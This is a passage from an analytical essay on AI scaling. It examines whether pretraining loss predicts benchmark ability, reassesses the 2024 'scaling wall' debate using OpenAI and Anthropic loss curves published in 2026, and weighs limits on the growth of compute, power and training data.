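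### How often the fits fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the results of Gadre and colleagues on each of the 46 tests separately. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use. This is compatible with Gadre and colleagues' success in predicting average scores, since they averaged only tests on which small models already did well.

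The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same line when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code, the models trained on C4 seemed to score much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, switching from web text to code reversed which training data looked better. A forecast that a given loss will bring a given score therefore applies only to loss measured on a particular body of text.

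Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared results on ten of the tests with those from a second group of researchers, and found different patterns on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved steadily in the other. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one set but none in the other, because the second group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The BoolQ result suggests that some failures would disappear with better data. The 39 percent figure comes from small models and may not apply to the largest ones.

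Lower loss may not predict higher scores on the hardest tests either. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tried earlier forecasting methods on graduate-level science questions or competitive programming. Both the successes and the failures come mostly from tests that are easy for today's best models.

### When the training data changes

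The OPT models all learned from the same text, and that matters a great deal. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 6,000 saved copies of models and varied the training text, tokenizer, architecture, size or training settings one at a time. It compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions.

Changing the training text moved the models onto a clearly different curve, but almost no other change made much difference. Even Llama and Mamba, which process text in very different ways, had similar losses on the test answers if they had trained on the same data and reached the same loss on general text.

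But this study measured only how much probability the models gave to correct answers, which is the predictable part of a multiple-choice score. One Mamba model's loss on the correct answers to ARC-Challenge fell steadily, following the fitted curve as well as it did on other tests, yet the model never scored above chance.

Lourie has since become more optimistic about loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as the training data stays the same, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. They compared two transformer designs with up to 134 million parameters and found that both showed the same relationship between loss and accuracy on several easy tests. This comparison covers only a small part of their claim, and they rely mainly on work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues for the rest.

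If the claim holds, a developer can improve a model's design without predicting its abilities, because a design that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the abilities that come with it. A forecaster still needs to know what those abilities are. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also warn that the relationship between loss and abilities no longer holds when the data changes, and developers change their data often.

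For example, a company might replace some of the news articles in its training text with mathematical proofs. The next model could have the same loss as the last one on a general sample of text and still be much better at mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can also raise scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. Changes in training text and post-training may both help explain why Ivanov found that open-weight models kept improving at a fixed perplexity.

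### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar problems

Even on a single simple task, a model can have a low loss and still give a wrong answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a January 2026 preprint from Google DeepMind, contains a proof about copying strings of zeros and ones. Suppose a model can copy some string of any length with near certainty. For a broad class of transformers, which includes most of those in use, changing one digit has less and less effect on the output as the string gets longer. Once the string is long enough, the model outputs the original string instead of the changed one.

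When a model copies a long string of digits and gets one wrong, the loss stays close to zero because the penalty for that digit is averaged over the whole string. The score is also close to zero, because a copy with one wrong digit counts as wrong. The researchers saw this pattern in a small model they trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

A second experiment tested how well the loss identifies the better of two models. The researchers trained a model on strings of up to 16 digits to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with a lower loss almost always scored better (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was slightly positive, so copies with a higher loss tended to score better. The most accurate copy had one of the worst losses because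 it was also one of the most confident.

The experiments used small models on artificial tasks, so they don't show how often this happens with ordinary text. But they do show that loss can stop being a good guide when the problems differ from those in training. Many forecasts are about such problems, including open questions in science and jobs much longer than any example in the training data.

### What a forecaster can predict

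Predictions have worked best when developers kept their data and methods the same, models already scored above chance, and the forecaster averaged many tests. Under those conditions, researchers have come within a few percent using a twentieth of the compute. Forecasts for single tests have sometimes been nearly as accurate over a short range, but they have also missed by 80 percent. They are least reliable when scores are close to chance, where a flat line may mean the ability is far away or about to appear.

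Some of the questions in Branwen's imaginary interview now have partial answers. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores to within 1.2 percentage points on Winogrande, a large set of puzzles modeled on the Winograd schemas. Their method could have settled a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on that test, at least for a model with a few times more compute than the previous one. Branwen's question about which ability would appear next is much harder to answer, because forecasters have no scores to fit a curve to until someone writes a test for that ability.

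## Whether scaling hit a wall in 2024, judged by loss figures published in 2026

In November 2024, few of the people arguing about whether scaling had hit a wall had seen a loss figure from a recent model, because AI companies kept those numbers secret. OpenAI published some two years later and Anthropic followed in December 2026, so outsiders can now check much of what people said then.

### The reports of November 2024

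The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had failed to meet expectations in the company's own tests. Within days, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting diminishing returns from scaling. The same month, TIME reported that the co-founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also noticed that more computing power no longer brought the same "intelligence improvements".

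Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and a strong believer in scaling, now said that performance gains from bigger models had plateaued. He stood to gain if size stopped mattering, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had less money and compute than its rivals. The established companies had at least as much at stake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if the company could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company".

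An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". OpenAI declined to comment, but Sam Altman replied "there is no wall" to a post in which Gary Marcus claimed vindication.

The models on sale didn't show whether scaling had hit a wall. Anthropic had updated its medium-sized model, Claude Sonnet, until it outperformed the larger Claude Opus, but it had not released a promised update to Opus, and Amodei would not give a date. Google had updated Gemini Pro but not the larger Gemini Ultra. OpenAI's o1-preview beat GPT-4o on some tests and lost to it on others, and OpenAI staff reportedly called it "GPT-4o with reasoning". All three companies were improving their models without releasing bigger ones. They might have tried bigger models and been disappointed, or found cheaper ways to improve.

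Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, thought it was too early to tell whether scaling had hit a wall. GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times as much compute, and it was only 19 months old. Another hundredfold increase would take up to a million specialized chips, and Elon Musk's supercomputer in Memphis, the largest of its kind, had 100,000. Nobody had yet tried an increase in compute as large as the previous one. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Sevilla also thought that their expectations had been extremely high, and that they had expected AI to be writing PhD theses already.

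### What each side meant by a wall

| Source | Claim | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | Orion fell short of expectations | Ability |
| Reuters and Bloomberg | Scaling brings diminishing returns | Not specified |
| Sutskever | Gains from bigger models have plateaued | Ability gained from size |
| Anthropic | No deviation from scaling laws | Loss |
| Altman | There is no wall | Not specified |
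| Marcus | Systems miss the laws' predictions, and "we are stuck" | Loss and ability |

Anthropic's statement and the report about Orion can both be true. A scaling law predicts loss, and a model can reach its predicted loss and still disappoint the people who test it, especially if they had high expectations. The two also concern different companies.

Marcus told TIME that AI companies "had these things they thought were mathematical laws" and that their systems were not meeting the predictions. Checking this requires comparing a model's loss with the loss its developer had predicted for that amount of compute, which can't be done from reports of disappointing results.

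Several people suspected a shortage of data. Marcus suggested there might not be enough fresh text left, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said high-quality data was particularly scarce for reasoning and mathematics. Erdil did not expect scaling to stop or AI progress to slow overall. He thought every tenfold increase in scale required new innovations.

A shortage of text can make scaling disappointing without breaking the 2022 formula, which has a separate term for the amount of training text. Under the corrected fit, a model like Chinchilla has a loss about 0.16 above the floor. If its developer made the model infinitely large but had no more text, the loss would still be about 0.07 above the floor. Reports that bigger models had stopped helping and that the scaling law was holding could then both be accurate.

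### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and the model got a lukewarm reception. According to Weights & Biases, which sells software for training models, the team that built GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining as compression and preferred loss to benchmarks as a measure of progress. On this view, even a small improvement in loss can change a model's behavior a great deal.

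The Epoch Capabilities Index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-4.5 scored 138, well above GPT-4o's 129 but below the 143 scored by o1, a smaller model trained to reason that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Customers could pay far more for GPT-4.5 than for o1 and get a model that scored lower on the index.

GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" and said it made about 80 percent fewer factual errors than o3 when it reasoned before answering. Many users were unimpressed, and some missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers.

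GPT-5's name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, which it beat by 24 points. But customers had already received most of that improvement through GPT-4o, o1 and o3. GPT-5 scored only 3 points higher than o3, which was less than four months old. A company that releases small upgrades every few months will rarely surprise anyone, even if its models improve as fast as before.

### OpenAI's loss stalls and then falls

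Jakub Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models on November 22, 2026. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Mowshowitz observes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, at 0.876, and GPT-5.5 had a similar loss in April 2026. By then the loss was falling quickly, and it soon reached 0.76 with the model that solved long-open mathematics problems.

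Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures and estimated from the data where the lines met. That point was February 2026, and the later line was 7.1 times as steep. The fit left out the newest model, which OpenAI had not released. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

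The earlier line makes the stall look milder than it was. It falls by about 0.07 from late 2022 to early 2026, but the loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. OpenAI made nearly all of that period's progress at the beginning.

Without compute figures, the chart can't show whether the stall contradicted a scaling law. GPT-4.5 is the most interesting case because it was larger than its predecessors. If it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, the 2020 law predicts a fall in loss from 0.91 to about 0.81, and the 2022 formula predicts the same if the floor for this code is 0.6. The actual loss of 0.876 would then be a serious shortfall. But if GPT-4.5 used only twice as much compute, the 2022 formula with the same floor predicts exactly 0.876. Both calculations use exponents from experiments on other text, so they can't be used to infer how much compute OpenAI used.

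gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, proposes a simple explanation for the whole curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as people in the industry widely believed, and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That was close to the point where METR's two lines meet. In the meantime OpenAI had acquired much more computing power than its pretraining runs were using, so it could increase their size several times in quick succession. The gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra fits this account, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four.

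gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. If it is right, OpenAI's loss stalled because the company had trouble training larger models, and it fell quickly in 2026 partly because the company was catching up. A forecaster who extended the steep line for several years would be treating a backlog as a permanent rate.

### Four models that separate loss from ability

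Jared Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with capability scores when he published Anthropic's own curve on December 4, 2026. His examples appear below beside Epoch AI's public scores, which change slightly when Epoch re-estimates the index.

| Model | Loss | Score given by Kaplan | Public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
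| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but has only the third-highest ability score, so ability depends on more than prediction. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved the models while hardly changing their loss.

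The table also contains evidence for pretraining. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. It was also newer, so some of its lead may have come from better post-training. Still, a 0.028 fall in loss accompanied a gain that most users of the index would consider large. The case for building GPT-4.5 was reasonable, but reinforcement learning had produced a bigger gain at the same time.

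The same thing happened outside OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek built on the same pretrained model, scored 140 less than a month later, and a new version of R1 reached 142 in May 2025.

The best score on the index across the industry has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. April is too early for reasoning models to be the cause, but the scores are noisy, so the estimated date could easily be several months off.

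Epoch AI points out in another analysis that, within a few months, developers began to use more compute per answer, do more reinforcement learning and train models to write out their reasoning. We can't tell from the loss figures how much each change contributed, but they do show that a company could improve its models rapidly while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

### Anthropic's loss curve

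Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this difference may come partly from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept declining.

The companies measured loss on different data, so nobody can use the two curves to tell whose models predict text better. Comparing the slopes has the same problem, since the same improvement in a model might lower its loss by 0.1 on computer code but only 0.05 on essays. Outsiders can compare when each curve bends and whether it is flat, but little else.

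The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the industry's 2024 acceleration in capability scores came from OpenAI, and that none is visible for Anthropic until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once. Epoch AI's table supports this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

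nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Others attribute its acceleration to AI agents that help with the company's research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method may raise the rate of progress once, while AI that speeds up AI research could raise it again and again.

Anthropic's early progress also makes its November 2024 statement more plausible. Its loss was falling and its scores were rising quickly while OpenAI's loss was flat. But pretraining doesn't explain all of that progress, since Anthropic's models could also reason at length from early 2025.

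### Could the shape come from the measurement?

Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artifact of how the company measured it. OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have trained with more focus on code. A company that replaced some novels in its training data with programs would lower its loss on code without finding a better way to train models. On OpenAI's chart, this would look like progress in pretraining.

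Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI has so little test data. A small sample affects large differences between models less than small ones. Every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample should move all the losses in the same direction. The gap of 0.002 between o1 and o3 is still too small to support a conclusion.

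Ivanov tested the objection by measuring the loss of open-weight models on nine datasets in three groups (web text, code and a miscellaneous collection), all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one group generally did well on the others, and Ivanov concluded that the focus on code doesn't matter much. This is only partly convincing, because his models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models usually predict everything better. That alone could produce a strong correlation between the groups, even if one company had recently lowered its loss on code by changing its training data.

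Ord's objection also applies mainly to the 2026 drop in loss. If OpenAI was already adding code to its training data in 2024 and 2025, the loss on code should have fallen then too, and the stall is harder to explain away.

A change of tokenizer could have exaggerated the stall. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.96 with the new tokenizer. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of nearly 6 percent instead of under 1 percent. The new tokenizer would not explain why the loss changed so little between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

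### Progress at a fixed loss in open models

OpenAI's figures come from one company and a handful of models. Ivanov's regression, which found that open-weight models kept improving at a fixed loss, covers several developers. He took every reasoning model with both a public index score and a pretrained version he could test, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for his machine. That left 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a straight-line relationship:

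index score = a + b · loss + c · release date

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the data, and the loss is adjusted so that the tokenizer doesn't affect it. The constant c is how many points higher a model scores for each year newer it is, at the same loss. Its fitted value was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight reasoning models improved over the period. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores.

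The result held up when Ivanov made small changes to his method. Larger changes, such as using models from only one developer, moved the estimate more, though 52 percent always stayed within the margin of error, which is wide because there are only 19 models.

OpenAI's models improved much faster than this at a fixed loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points in eleven months, or about 24 points a year. Ivanov included only reasoning models, so his regression leaves out the one-time gain from teaching a model to reason. The regression may be a better guide to what post-training adds each year once every developer uses reinforcement learning. But open-weight developers can also train on the answers of stronger closed models, while the companies that build those models have no stronger model to train on.

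The estimate is least certain for the proposal that prompted it, slowing AI down by capping loss. A cap would give leading companies a strong reason to put all their effort into post-training.

### Why ability did not speed up when loss did

Improvement on the main indexes has not sped up with the rapid fall in loss, though one might have expected it to, since OpenAI's models kept improving even when loss was flat. According to Techkoll, METR found no change of trend in early 2026 in either the Epoch index or its own METR Capability Index.

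Epoch AI's public scores also show no large acceleration. OpenAI's score rose by about 14 points a year from o1-preview in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and by 13 to 14 points a year from then to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The second period is short and each score is uncertain by a few points, but a large acceleration should still be visible. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. If the same fall in loss still added 10 points, OpenAI's loss in 2026 was falling fast enough to add more than 50 points a year.

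Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation on December 5. They think models differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, the text a model writes before its final answer. A model that uses them well can break a problem into steps, notice a mistake and try another method. These skills don't lower the loss, which measures how well a model immediately predicts each token in a text someone else wrote. On the Epoch and METR indexes, models can write as much as they need, so both better pretraining and better use of output raise their scores. The researchers believe the balance between the two has changed over time at OpenAI.

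Invented numbers show how this could produce a straight line:

| Points gained per year | From better pretraining | From better use of output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2026 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

There is good evidence that OpenAI's models got better at using the tokens they write while the loss was flat. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better than o3 on several kinds of problem while writing 50 to 80 percent fewer tokens. Epoch AI's findings are also consistent with this. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of ability around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test. That test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, so there is less room to benefit from a long process of trial and error.

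The timing is the difficult part of the explanation, because gains from better use of output must have slowed at about the same time as gains from pretraining grew, and by a similar amount. This could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, or if the easiest gains from reasoning had run out. The METR researchers offer their explanation only as a possibility, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. A test that limits every model to a short answer would help check it, since scores on that test should have risen faster in 2026 if the researchers are right.

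The indexes may also miss some of the improvement. Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, so a model that starts solving open research problems gets no extra credit for it. An average over many subjects can also hide a sharp rise in one of them. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and a record 170 for mathematics, but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

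METR's time horizons, another way to look for an acceleration, also show steady growth. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on the estimates that replaced that figure, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The November 2026 update gives almost the same figure, 3.6 months, although OpenAI's loss had started falling faster in between. However, a trend fitted to several years of models would take time to reflect a recent change.

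Long tasks are also becoming a less reliable measure. METR (2026) explained in March that it was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models, which made its results more sensitive to how researchers analyze them. Fixing one modeling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and affected older models less. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a 20 percent cut sets the trend back by only about five weeks, but a mistake that mainly affects the newest models can also change the apparent slope. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

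### Who was right about 2024

The reports of a slowdown were right about OpenAI's pretraining. When Altman wrote that there was no wall, the loss of his company's released models had barely changed in 20 months, and except in GPT-4.5, it barely changed for another year. But anyone who took the reports to mean that models would stop improving was badly wrong. OpenAI's index score rose by 27 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, about twice the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Altman was therefore right about ability, at least on tasks that benchmarks can measure.

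Sutskever's claim that gains from bigger models had plateaued described OpenAI fairly well until the end of 2025. Whether it still holds depends on what caused the fall in loss in 2026. If OpenAI mainly used more compute, scaling was working again. If it found better data or training methods, it may have needed the new ideas that Sutskever and Erdil thought scaling required. gw's account includes both causes.

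Anthropic's statement has held up as well as anyone could expect of a claim about secret data, since its loss did keep falling. But a scaling law predicts how far the loss should fall for a given amount of compute. Anthropic, like OpenAI, plotted its loss against time, so readers can't tell from the plot whether the loss fell as far as the law predicts.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was more cautious than either side. He doubted that a few months were enough to judge by and told TIME that "you could hit a plateau and then hit extremely rapid gains", a pattern that OpenAI's loss followed almost exactly.

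Marcus was wrong that AI was stuck, but his claim that systems were missing the predictions of the scaling laws is still open. If OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, a flat loss in that time is not evidence against the laws. GPT-4.5 is better evidence for Marcus, because OpenAI did make that model bigger and its loss was less than 4 percent below GPT-4's. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it used for each model.

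## Whether the inputs can keep growing exponentially

A scaling law relates loss to compute, so a forecast for 2028 or 2030 also needs an assumption about how fast compute will grow. If that growth slows, yearly progress slows too, even if the law holds.

### From fourfold growth to 1.5-fold

Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and the rate drops to 1.5-fold. Under the 2020 law, each year multiplies the loss by the growth rate raised to the power −0.05:

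4^−0.05 = 0.933 and 1.5^−0.05 = 0.980

The loss used to fall by 6.7 percent a year and now falls by 2.0 percent, less than a third as fast. The slowdown is similar under the 2022 formula, where the loss above the floor used to fall by about 20 percent a year and now falls by 6 or 7 percent.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that pace, a fixed training budget would pay for a run about 1.5 times as large every year.

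Better algorithms soften the blow. The table adds the threefold yearly gain that Forethought took from Epoch AI.

| Compute growth | Gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in loss | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | none | 6.7% | 10 |
| 1.5× | none | 2.0% | 34 |
| 4× | 3× | 11.7% | 5.6 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 7.2% | 9.2 |

With the algorithmic gain included, the slowdown reduces yearly progress by less than 40 percent instead of 70 percent. The last row depends on algorithms continuing to improve at the same pace while compute growth slows, which is doubtful.

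### How long compute can outgrow the chip supply

Epoch AI publishes growth rates for several inputs, and the fastest ones depend on slower ones.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× |
| The world's stock of AI computing power, 2025 | about 3× |
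| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Length of a training run | 1.4× |

A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's only if the company takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

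Speeding up the supply would be extremely expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. To keep compute growing fourfold a year after the spare capacity is gone, spending would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. But it also rejects the idea of a sudden halt in 2029. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding to their stock of chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep training new models on existing hardware.

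Limits on power have not yet stopped AI companies from expanding their data centers. OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and the company expected to reach the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so the decisions companies make now will determine much of the compute available in 2028.

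Training runs also can't keep getting longer. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for a long time, or start later with better chips and methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, each year of waiting multiplies the value of a month's training by about 4. A run of T years then achieves an amount of effective compute proportional to

T · 4.05^(−T)

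which is greatest when T = 1/ln(4.05), or about 8.6 months. That is the limit Epoch AI gives, and it expects training runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers could make up for the loss by using more chips at once, but those have to come from the same limited supply. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would drop to under five months.

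Usable text may last a little longer. Longterm Wiki, citing Epoch AI, puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a single training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 operations would use all of it. That is more than 50 times the compute of the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run would reach that level in two and a half years. At 60 tokens per parameter, a run with a third of that compute would use all the text. Developers can, however, reuse text or generate more.

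### Most Claude models used under 10^26 operations

These limits matter only if better models need much larger training runs. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took far fewer.

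Most Claude models used surprisingly little compute, at most 10^26 operations. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 in early 2023, and growth by a factor of four each year would bring that to about 1.8 × 10^27 by mid-2026, at least 18 times what most Claude models used. Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast growth of half an order of magnitude a year, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude over the same period, but these models were at most 0.7 above GPT-4. Their abilities had still improved enormously, so a forecaster who knew only the true compute figures would have expected far too little from them.

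*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that McCandlish's count includes post-training, and therefore reinforcement learning. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and that Opus 5.5 may have too. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable model. That would still be less than Grok 4 used, but it would mean Anthropic's best models continued to benefit from larger runs.

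The statement also covers only the training of the models themselves. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak speed and costs $2.50 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $175 million, less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers and running experiments, among other things.

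The same day, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, because algorithms have come to dominate progress. He added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Slower growth in the size of training runs would therefore matter less than the 2020 law implies, but slower growth in a company's total compute could still hurt.

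### Do better algorithms change the slope?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI uses an estimate of threefold a year, with a range from two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that puts many benchmarks on one scale, found higher rates that were broadly consistent with earlier work. Rumors from inside the companies put the rate at tenfold a year.

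Prices have fallen even faster than most of these estimates. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the decline as faster than for any other transformative technology. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry review, gives a fall of about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or nearly the same yearly rate. But falling prices reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms. They also track an ability that some model already has, so a 13-fold fall doesn't mean that the best model improves by the same factor.

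Forecasts depend on whether a new algorithm shifts the loss curve or makes it steeper. If the algorithm cuts the compute needed to reach any given loss by the same factor, the curve shifts and the exponent stays at 0.05, as Toby Ord assumed. If the saving grows with the size of the run, the curve gets steeper and the exponent increases.

Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If the saving grew smoothly between those sizes, the loss curve's exponent would rise from 0.05 to about 0.056. Halving the loss would then take about 260,000 times the compute instead of a million times.

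In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, had a different scaling exponent from the LSTMs that came before them. The benefits of most other innovations they tested depended little on scale. They estimate that the switch to transformers accounts for most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that they could explain. So the slope can change, but the largest known change happened years ago.

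If algorithmic savings grow with scale, measured algorithmic progress depends partly on growing compute, so slower hardware growth would slow algorithmic progress too. Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model. The apparent gain is a little over threefold. If the company had used the new methods at the old size, the gain might have been 2.5-fold. Most of the one-year gain would therefore remain without the extra compute, though much less might remain when the gain is measured over a thousandfold increase in compute. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

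### Ord on reinforcement learning and longer answers

OpenAI's o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more inference, the compute used while answering. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the slopes of the two straight lines in OpenAI's charts. A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore had to scale up by about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference to produce the same gain.

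Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the gain from one GPT generation. Earlier research suggested that a thousandfold increase in inference would bring a similar gain. Ord doubled the orders of magnitude for reinforcement learning, from three to six, which gives a millionfold increase.

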